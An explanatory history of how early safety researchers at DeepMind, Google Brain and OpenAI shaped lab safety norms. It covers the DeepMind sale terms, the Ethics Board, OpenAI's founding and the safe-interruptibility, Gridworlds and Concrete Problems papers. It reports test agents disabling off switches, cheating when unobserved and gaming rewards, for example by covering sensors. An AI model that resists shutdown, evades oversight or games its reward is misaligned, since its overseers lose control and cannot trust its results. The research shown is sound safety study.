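# Early safety researchers inside AI labs and the norms they set

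## What would it mean for a norm to come from the early safety researchers?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. These labs now share several safety practices. They train models from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to maximise a reward that a second model has inferred from people's choices between outputs. They often give access to a new model in steps while watching for misuse (staged release), and they organise attempts to make it fail or cause harm so that they can fix the problems first (red-teaming). Most also publish scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous capabilities, and system cards, which describe a product's uses, test results and known risks.

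The early safety researchers were a few dozen people worried about advanced AI who joined DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI between about 2014 and 2018 and built the first safety teams there. The term also includes policy staff who shared their aim. Most of the group were existential-safety researchers, whose main concern is catastrophe or loss of human control from advanced AI. AI ethics researchers are a different group, concerned with harms such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable decisions from systems already in use.

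Anyone who says that a norm came from the early safety researchers is making a claim about what would have happened if the same three labs had hired only people with other interests, which nobody has observed. The order of events suggests a simple story in which these researchers invented the practices and the rest of the industry adopted them, and that story may be right for some practices.

### The labs and the field, 2014 to 2018

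DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group, started in California in 2011 and merged with DeepMind in 2023. OpenAI opened in San Francisco at the end of 2015 as a non-profit, with Elon Musk among its backers. Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu also ran large AI research groups, which are useful for comparison because they started without safety teams of this kind.

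"Frontier" has to be relative to the time, or none of these would qualify. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a fixed threshold that no model from 2014 to 2018 came near.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) describes a tiny field that spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. By 2016, spending had grown to about $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations. Even so, DeepMind probably had only three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of that year, most of them new arrivals, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. These staffing numbers are based on hearsay about hiring,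 and the companies had not confirmed them.

Outside that circle, many AI experts gave the subject little time. Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people feared superintelligent machines within decades, while others ignored the issue or thought it science fiction. The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, a co-inventor of Google Brain (Time, 2017) who was then chief scientist at Baidu. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Ng wrote in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that his reason was that AI was still very limited. A commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") quoted him giving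 a second reason: "I don't know how to productively work on that."

Ng did not speak for the whole profession. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed authors from the two main machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. The questionnaire included an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the risk from highly advanced AI whose goals do not match ours. About 70% of respondents thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% said that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Only about 8% said it was more valuable. Their forecasts help explain the gap, since in aggregate they gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years.

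The early safety researchers were unusual in acting on the problem when they did. Most people in the profession accepted that the problem existed but wanted to leave it for later, so the profession might well have taken it up unprompted once the systems improved. This is a reason to expect that the early researchers introduced some practices sooner, and to ask for good evidence before concluding that those practices would never have existed without them.

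### Norms, promises and laws

A safety norm is a practice that labs follow and that people criticise them for omitting, whether or not a law requires it. An encyclopedia entry on the social science of *Norms* lists three components that many definitions share: a norm is a rule about behaviour, people other than its target enforce it (disapproval is enough), and the members of a group recognise it and feel entitled to enforce it. A habit that nobody would criticise a lab for dropping is not a norm in this sense, because it lacks the second and third components.

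A published promise is weaker than a norm because it applies only to the lab that made it. If one lab announces that it will test every model for help with biological weapons and then doesn't, it has broken its word, but nobody yet thinks worse of a rival that never promised. The promise becomes a norm when journalists, researchers or the lab's own staff start asking the rival where its tests are.

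Scaling policies began as promises, became a norm and then became law. In its 2025 act, the California legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of such frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that their reporting was uneven. The act requires any developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and comply with a framework, and forbids false statements about compliance. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering the state to check their claims. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that nothing in California law sets a substantive standard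 that a model must meet before release. The norm therefore still matters a good deal, because the law requires a lab to have a framework but leaves the lab, its staff and its critics to settle how demanding it is.

The people who start a norm may not be the ones who spread it. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), a standard work on norms between states, divides a norm's life into emergence, a "cascade" of adoption, and internalisation, and argues that different motives drive each stage. They define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", a definition quoted in *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019). If AI labs behave at all like states in this respect, a handful of researchers might explain why a practice emerged but very little about why a tenth company adopted it.

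### Three degrees of credit, four tests

A group can get credit for a practice in three ways. It originates a practice that would not exist without it, hastens one that would otherwise have come later, and shapes one that would otherwise have taken another form. A group can hasten and shape the same practice. The 

distinction between originating and hastening depends on the date chosen, because "would not exist" means "would not exist by a given date". With December 2026 as the date, a group originated a practice if, without the group, the practice would have been delayed long enough to still be missing today.

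Four questions help to settle which degree of credit, if any, the evidence supports.

1. Did the researchers' version come first? Dated papers, blog posts and policies can usually answer this. An earlier version elsewhere rules out originating, though the researchers may still have hastened the practice inside AI labs or changed its form.
2. Is there a documented link of people or texts? A citation would do, or a shared author, or an employee who moved to another lab and wrote its policy. Without a link, a resemblance between two labs' practices may be coincidence.
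3. Did others reach the practice independently? If a group with no ties to the researchers arrived at the same thing eighteen months later, then eighteen months is about the most that the researchers can have hastened it.
4. Were other causes sufficient? Customers may have demanded the practice, or a scandal or a regulator may have forced it, or engineers may have carried it over from an older industry.

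Dates and links can show that the researchers contributed, but not how much of the result would have existed without them. That depends on whether others arrived at the norm independently and what else could have caused it, which are much harder to establish. For example, a large developer that publishes a framework in 2026 may do so out of conviction or to avoid a penalty under the California act. Since the law alone would be enough to explain publication, such a framework is almost no evidence about the norm, and frameworks published before the law are better evidence.

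### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a safety team introduces a way of testing models before release, and labs adopt it in 2019. Suppose also that without the team, other people would have introduced the same tests in 2022. (Both dates are made up.) The team then deserves credit for three extra years of testing and for any lasting effects of those years.

Suppose the industry's new models contain ten serious faults a year and the tests catch six of them. The team's early start then keeps 18 faults from reaching the public from 2019 through 2021. It adds nothing from 2022 on, because the tests would have existed by then anyway.

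The answer changes if the later version would have been weaker. Suppose the people who arrived in 2022 had less time and less interest, and their tests would have caught four faults a year instead of six. The team then shaped the practice as well as hastening it, and is also responsible for the two extra faults caught each year from 2022 on, for as long as the weaker version would have stayed weak. But a later version might have caught eight faults a year if its designers had learned from three years of public failures. In that case, if labs keep using the 2019 tests because they are used to them, they catch two fewer faults a year because of the early start.

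| Version that would have come in 2022 | Extra faults caught, 2019–2021 | Extra faults caught, 2022–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong (6 a year) | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Weaker (4 a year) | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Stronger (8 a year) | 18 | −8 | 10 |

In the last row the whole benefit is gone by the end of 2030.

The lasting effects of those three years are harder to measure. If legislators in 2021 copied the tests into a statute, the statute would still have effects long after 2022. In the other history, they would have had either nothing to copy or something different. The year 2022 would also be a guess in any real case. If others might have arrived at any point between 2020 and 2024, the estimate should be that the norm came one to five years sooner.

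### Two traps in the evidence

Much of what is known about these teams comes from people who were on them or close to them. They know the most, but they also have reasons to remember their part as large. Some have reason to remember it as small, since a researcher who regrets what a method led to may prefer to believe that it was inevitable. Bias can also enter without dishonesty, through what people decide to count. The tally by AI Impacts covers projects that called themselves AI safety or that people in the field named as such. It leaves out work on verification and control in mainstream computer science, which is harder to assess, and its author says so. A reader who mistook the tally for a census of everyone working on the problem would conclude that nobody else could have produced the practices, but only because of how the projects were counted. Documents from the time deserve more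 weight than later recollection, and so does testimony that goes against the speaker's interest.

The other mistake is to count each lab as an independent case. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If nine villages copied a custom from a tenth, the ten villages count as one case. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so a practice common to both companies is weak evidence that labs tend to discover it by themselves. The early teams were also connected to one another. AI Impacts mentions several key researchers who had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from the same few non-profits and academic groups. Copying is good evidence that labs are linked, so a copied practice can't show that they arrived at it independently. The informative cases are labs with different staff and funders, and practices that appeared before the early researchers had published theirs.

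### Why an early start might matter

All this matters beyond the historical record only if a delay of a few years can make a lasting difference. The best-known argument that it can is by Toby Ord, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute. In "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk" (2014), Ord asked when people who want to prevent a distant catastrophe should do their work.

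Ord's first consideration, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. People see far-off problems poorly, so someone who spends a decade on making AI safe may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that the work "was going to get done anyway by mainstream AI research". Other considerations favour starting early, and the one that bears on norms is course setting. Correcting an effort that is heading in the wrong direction is worth more the sooner it happens, because all the later work then follows the better direction. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was less than a tenth as valuable in 2014 as it would be later, and that work on growth or direction was ten times as valuable. These were rough judgements, not derived from data, and they assumed that most of the risk from AI was still 25 to 35 years away.

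He allowed for exceptions. Early technical research might give a subject enough academic standing to draw in mainstream researchers. He later added his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt's point that if the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each early contribution counts for more.

Ord was writing about how a small community should spend its time, and he did not discuss company practices. Applied to the labs, his reasoning suggests that a technical method from 2017 is the kind of contribution others were most likely to duplicate, while a norm about how labs should behave could matter much more if later labs keep to it. That condition is crucial because labs can rewrite their policies, and California even requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. If a company drops a practice as soon as it becomes burdensome, starting early adds only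 a few years of use. An early norm can also be a bad one, and by the same reasoning, setting it early makes it more harmful.

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* (2026) with an example. When he first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out. The field's growth is hard to dispute, but as evidence of who deserves credit for it, the example is a participant's recollection. It doesn't show whether governments facing much more capable AI would have created such a field by themselves.

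## How did safety work begin inside DeepMind?

Concern about advanced AI at DeepMind began with its founders. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, met Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand, at University College London. They bonded in 2009 at a lecture in which Legg warned about superintelligent machines. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do.

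DeepMind's founders also got some of their first money through people who worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher known for his warnings about the technology, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million. The safety researchers who joined DeepMind later therefore did not have to persuade its founders that the problem existed.

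### The terms of the sale

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But by the end of 2012, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept these conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million.

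On this account, the founders gave up money for safety terms, but those terms were probably one of several reasons for choosing Google. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives other reasons for Hassabis's choice. According to a LessWrong review of the book, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, and the reviewer writes that Hassabis preferred Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

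The oversight condition was written into a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which both companies signed in the year before the sale. In 2019, Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* revealed the contract in the Economist's magazine *1843*. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Hodson's source, an unnamed person familiar with the deal, considered this solid legal backing rather than a cosmetic concession. But nobody had built an AGI in 2014 or expected one soon, so the promise required little of Google at the time.

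### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. According to the Times article, reprinted in full in ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), those present included Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin; its chairman, Eric Schmidt; the investor Reid Hoffman; and the philosopher Toby Ord.

At the board's last meeting, DeepMind's founders reported that they were pressing ahead and that the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He predicted an explosion of disinformation and said the public would blame Google for lost jobs, so Google should share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed, but Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

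In 2019 Hodson described the Ethics Board as a working safeguard and reported that all three founders sat on it, which is hard to reconcile with this account. The two accounts are compatible if the contract remained in force while the board it named did nothing. In that case, DeepMind had a right it could use only after building an AGI, and no oversight of the work leading up to one.

### Did the meeting help to create OpenAI?

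OpenAI opened four months later, with Musk and Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best AI developers together in a single team because he thought a race would be dangerous. If DeepMind's attempt at oversight gave its plans to people who then set up a competitor, the attempt did harm by its founders' standards. Mallaby reports that Hassabis was angry with Musk and Hoffman, who had come to SpaceX as guests. In a passage that the *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that they then "used what they had heard to double-cross him."

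Emails from the time make it unlikely that the meeting gave Musk the idea. On 25 May 2015, almost twelve weeks before the meeting, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A longer version in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that Altman already had in mind a "Manhattan Project for AI" and some kind of non-profit to hold the technology for the world.

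Musk also had his own reasons. He was bitter about his failed bid for DeepMind. At his birthday party in July 2015 he quarrelled with Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk later called the insult "the last straw". He complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" in emails quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, and two of OpenAI's other founders recalled his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

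Musk also did not need the meeting to learn how fast DeepMind was moving, since he had been an investor. In November 2014 he wrote in an online comment, recorded in Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was advancing. He may have left the meeting more determined, or learned something specific there. At most, the meeting seems to have brought OpenAI's founding forward by a few months.

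### Project Mario

In late 2015, DeepMind's founders also began talks with Google about independence, under the code name Project Mario. Mallaby describes a plan for a nine-member board divided into three equal blocks, in which no block could outvote the other two. Google would have kept its investment but lost the power to decide alone what happened to DeepMind's most important technology.

The talks went on for more than five years. Mallaby also documents considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who took a nearer-term view of AI than Google's founders. The article reprinted by ABS News Service says that DeepMind tried to break away in 2017 and that Google responded by raising the pay and stock awards of DeepMind's founders and staff, who stayed. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, a summary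 of a Wall Street Journal report, says that DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had called off the talks. DeepMind had been seeking a separate legal structure for its sensitive research.

A smaller oversight body at DeepMind was also short-lived. Suleyman had set up an independent panel to review the company's health division, which handled patient data from British hospitals. Hodson reports that one member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and according to several people Suleyman scoffed at the request. (DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this.) The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that members could speak openly. Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb the health division, and it disbanded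 the panel the following April. Suleyman would not give outsiders real power over his own division, even though he had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to make Google accept an ethics board.

The ban on military use left more public evidence. In July 2018 DeepMind signed a pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The pledge was narrower than the 2014 condition, which had ruled out all military uses.

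### The first safety team

The founders' governance plans required Google to give up control, and the talks dragged on. In the meantime, DeepMind was able to build a safety research team, which needed only salaries and computers.

DeepMind scientist Laurent Orseau was working on safety by the first half of 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) announced his paper on the subject on 1 June. Business Insider later reported that DeepMind had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group, and that it was unclear when the group had formed. The three probably arrived in the second half of 2016, because the article mentions savings on Google's electricity bill that DeepMind announced that July.

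The sources disagree about whether the researchers hired in late 2016 joined an existing group. Business Insider's wording and Krakovna's own announcement both imply that they did. But AI Impacts estimates that DeepMind had three or four full-time safety staff at the end of 2016, most of them new, which allows for about one earlier member. Most likely, Orseau and perhaps Legg had worked on safety for some time, and a team in the ordinary sense began with the late 2016 hires.

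Two of the three recruits came from the small field of existential-safety research. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Leike was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and had applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to decision-making.

### An agent that does not mind the off switch

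Orseau wrote his 2016 paper with Stuart Armstrong, who worked at both the Oxford institute and MIRI. Armstrong had proposed an approach to the problem in 2015, so this line of research has a documented route from the non-profits to DeepMind.

The problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot learns that going out often earns nothing, so it has more reason to stay in and neglect the more important job of carrying boxes. An agent with more options might learn to disable its off switch.

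Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that would learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. It would then have no reason to avoid interruptions, or to seek them. Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as an event in its surroundings. When an interruption begins, the agent follows a fixed "interruption policy", such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. Its behaviour becomes a mixture:

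θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (the agent's own policy)

Here *I*, between 0 and 1, indicates how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often interruptions happen. θ has to start below 1, because if operators always stopped the agent at the same spot, it would never explore beyond it. θ then rises towards 1 as the agent learns. This means the interruption switch sometimes fails early in training.

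A calculation in the paper shows what goes wrong without this safeguard. One route gives a reward of 1 per step but leads through a place where, at least half the time, the agent is interrupted and loses its reward. A second route gives 0.9 per step with no interruptions. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the first route is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 with them, while the second is worth 1.8. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore always choose the second route. A safely interruptible agent learns to prefer the first, as its designers intended.

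Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, rates each action as if the agent will take the best available action next, even if it doesn't, so interruptions do not distort the ratings. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it needs a small modification. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that designers could make even an idealised agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, safely interruptible. They offered this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

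The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply only to a finite world in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, and they describe its behaviour only after unlimited learning. The paper also assumes that the designers have written the right reward function. According to a follow-up, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the definition does not extend naturally to several agents, because each may learn from the others' interruptions.

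### Testing agents in small worlds

In November 2017 the team published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which turned this problem and seven others into tests that anyone could run. Each test puts an agent in a simple world on a grid of at most ten cells by ten. The agent sees a reward, while a hidden "performance function" scores how well it does what the designers want. Tests where the two differ are specification problems, because the agent's instructions are incomplete. The others are robustness problems, where the instructions are right but hard to carry out.

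The researchers trained two recent agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world.

| Problem | Type | Possible failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Specification | Disabling the off switch | A2C did so; Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions |
| Side effects | Specification | Pushing a box where nobody can move it back | Both ignored whether the move was reversible |
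| Absent supervisor | Specification | Taking a forbidden short cut when unobserved | Both did so |
| Reward gaming | Specification | Scoring points in a boat race without going round the track | Both did so |
| Self-modification | Robustness | Drinking whisky that makes later moves mostly random | Rainbow drank it; the test did not suit A2C |
| Changed conditions | Robustness | Walking into lava that has moved since training | Both did badly |
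| Adversaries | Robustness | Letting an opponent predict its choices | A2C did almost perfectly; Rainbow struggled |
| Safe exploration | Robustness | Falling into water while learning | Both fell in more than 100 times |

Ord suggested a second test of reward gaming, in which the agent received a reward for every tomato plant that looked watered. Both agents learned to put a bucket over their heads, which made all the plants look watered.

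Q-learning, the method Rainbow is based on, explains both its success with the off switch and its failure with the whisky. Rainbow learns what would be best if it could always act on its own choices. That makes it indifferent to interruptions, as the 2016 theory predicted, although the team had to make a small change to its code. It also makes Rainbow underestimate the whisky's effect, because Q-learning values drinking as if the agent would still walk straight to the goal afterwards. When the team switched Rainbow to the Sarsa rule, it learned to leave the whisky alone.

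Leike and colleagues expected the agents to fail the specification tests, since nobody had designed them to optimise a score they could not see. The results are therefore better evidence that the problems exist than that they are hard to solve. They also argue that specification problems deserve priority. An agent usually earns more reward by becoming more robust, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. Companies may have similar incentives, because customers will complain about a robot that walks into a hazard, but one that cheats when nobody is looking may still sell well.

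The paper's suggested remedy was to learn the reward from people, which members of the team had already tried in a 2017 paper with OpenAI. In November 2018 the team published a longer research plan built on the same idea.

### A third category, and a team that lasted

Leike and colleagues had warned that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists. In 2018 Ortega and other members of the team added a third category, assurance, to specification and robustness. Specification now meant making a system's behaviour match what its operators really intend, and robustness meant keeping it within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance meant being able to understand and control a running system by inspecting what it does and stepping in when necessary. Off switches, which the 2017 paper had treated as a specification problem, also fit under assurance.

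The division spread beyond DeepMind to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, whose brief sorts the problems of AI safety into the same three groups. DeepMind continued to work on robustness, and DeepMind (2019) reported that many image-recognition models that seemed robust against weak attacks classified almost no images correctly under stronger ones.

The effort had grown by late 2017, when eight people at DeepMind, including Legg, co-wrote the gridworlds paper, though not all of them worked only on safety. The safety research continued after the Ethics Board stopped meeting. It may have lasted because it barely constrained Google, since none of these papers obliged DeepMind to delay a model or let an outsider inspect one. DeepMind did not publish a scaling policy until its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

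## How did safety work begin at Google Brain and OpenAI?

Google Brain's safety work began with a paper in June 2016, three weeks after DeepMind's paper on off switches. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about machine-learning systems that do harm by accident. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain were the lead authors, and their co-authors were Dan Mané, also of Google Brain; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley; and John Schulman of OpenAI, which was then about six months old.

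"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by poor design. The paper did not cover privacy, security, fairness or economics, but it expressed strong support for work on all four.

### A robot that cleans offices

The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. The paper groups the five problems under three points where the robot's designers can go wrong.

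A robot's designers may give it the wrong objective. Suppose it earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and going around it takes longer, the robot will probably knock the vase over, which is a *negative side effect*. The robot may also find a way to earn the reward without doing the work, which is *reward hacking*. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its own vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

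The problem of *scalable oversight* arises when designers know what they want from a system but can't check its behaviour often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask people about every object it finds, but in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei pointed out that nobody would sell such a robot. The robot has to learn to behave well from only a few answers.

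Even with the right objective, a cleaning robot can do harm because of how it learns. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet (*safe exploration*). A robot that learned its job in a factory may use chemicals too harsh for an office (*robustness to distributional shift*).

The section on side effects shows why these problems are harder than they look. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for any change from the room's starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes that people make. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing may be the most destructive choice when the robot is carrying something heavy.

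A third idea is to penalise an agent's influence, using a measure called empowerment, which counts in bits how precisely the agent's actions control what happens next. But this measure ignores the size of the effect, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit because it is either pressed or not. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash a vase now so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues offered these ideas as starting points for research, not as solutions.

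### An old worry in new terms

In 2016, the public argument about AI accidents was mostly about superintelligence, and above all about a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Amodei and colleagues thought that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. But they kept the substance of the earlier concerns, describing reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", the older name for an agent tampering with its own reward, and discussing side effects as a version of what earlier writers had called "low impact agents".

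The companies' announcements had the same aim. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) wrote that it was essential to "ground concerns in real machine learning research". In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman acknowledged that many researchers had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today".

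Amodei became interested in safety through ordinary failures. In Conn's transcript, he told the catastrophic-risk researcher Seth Baum that he had worked on speech recognition, where a system could be almost as good as a person on clear, unaccented speech and terrible on anything else. He also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted problems that he could test, fail at and test again. He called this difference from their approach "tactical". He saw Bostrom's scenarios as the paper's five problems occurring in a system more powerful than any human.

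In a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company released in December 2024, a speaker who was most likely Olah, a co-author, called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* "almost a kind of political project". The plan was to collect problems that people already agreed were reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. He had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. He also said that the list "hasn't held up that well" and that these were probably not the right problems. His criticism deserves some weight, since an author has little reason to criticize his own best-known safety paper.

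The paper seems to have succeeded politically. Ng had said that he did not know how to work productively on the dangers of advanced AI, and the paper offered five ways to start. Amodei told Baum that the reaction was more positive than he had expected. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, written for the Future of Life Institute a few months before she joined DeepMind, Krakovna (2016) called the paper a milestone. Four of the five problems reappeared in DeepMind's gridworld tests the following year.

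"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was only partly original as research. It cited a sizeable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking, and OpenAI's announcement said that many of the problems were not new. Mainstream researchers would probably have kept working on safe exploration and distributional shift anyway, because a robot that breaks itself while learning is a problem for its owner. The stronger claim for the early safety researchers is that they put all five of the paper's problems on one list and made it respectable to work on them inside a company.

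*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared under the names of Google, OpenAI and two universities, but its six authors were more closely connected than that suggests. In a blog post with the same title, Karnofsky (2016) described four of them as friends and technical advisors of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker he led that was looking for AI safety research to fund.

### OpenAI's first safety and policy staff

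The two lead authors soon left Google Brain for OpenAI, Amodei by August 2016 and Olah later. Amodei also had a family connection to OpenAI through his sister Daniela, who had worked under Brockman at the payments company Stripe. In the Anthropic conversation, she recalled telling Brockman, while he was starting OpenAI, that Dario was the smartest person she knew.

Amodei led OpenAI's safety work until about 2018, when he took on a broader role directing research. Christiano joined in 2017 and worked on training from human feedback. The team was tiny at first, but Amodei told Baum that since he moved to OpenAI, both newcomers to machine learning and people who had been in the field for some time had told him they wanted to work on safety.

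OpenAI also took a broader view of who could do safety work. One engineer in the Anthropic conversation wanted to help with AI safety around 2016, and some of the people he consulted said he would need to be very good at decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. OpenAI told him he could help by doing engineering.

The policy group formed around Jack Clark, a journalist who had covered AI for Bloomberg. He had met Amodei in 2015 and written a story about the *Concrete Problems* paper. In 2016 he asked Bloomberg to make him its full-time AI reporter and double his salary, knowing it would refuse. He then resigned to join OpenAI. He still has emails telling him that the move was the worst mistake of his life. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute, joined the group later.

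These groups concentrated on research and on the long term. Day-to-day protection against abuse came later, from a different tradition. After OpenAI built its language model GPT-3 in 2020, Daniela Amodei, who had run "trust and safety" teams at Stripe, asked her colleagues whether they had heard of the term. Internet companies use it for their work against fraud and harmful use. This is a small piece of evidence that the safety researchers do not deserve credit for everything labs now call safety.

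### The jackass trophy

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman revealed a little about the company's early culture. He accused them of turning a charity into a way to enrich insiders, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. One of the last witnesses was Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", who had joined as an intern in September 2017 and become a full-time employee that December.

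Achiam described an all-hands meeting in February 2018, at which Musk explained to 50 or 60 employees why he was leaving OpenAI's board. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk said that Tesla would compete with OpenAI for engineers, that he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind, and that he wanted to move faster on his own. Several safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race to build AGI. Achiam told Musk that a race was an "unsafe proposition". By Achiam's account, Musk became defensive and called him a jackass.

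At the next all-hands meeting, his colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The American Bazaar reports that Amodei and David Luan, another OpenAI employee at the time, gave him the trophy.

Achiam was not a neutral witness. He testified for his employer, praised its leaders and admitted under cross-examination that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million. His story also suited OpenAI's lawyers, who wanted to undermine Musk's reputation as a champion of AI safety. Lopatto (2026), who reported from the courtroom, wrote that Musk thought he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass" but denied calling anyone a jackass. The judge declined to admit the trophy as evidence. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May but did not have to decide whose account was correct.

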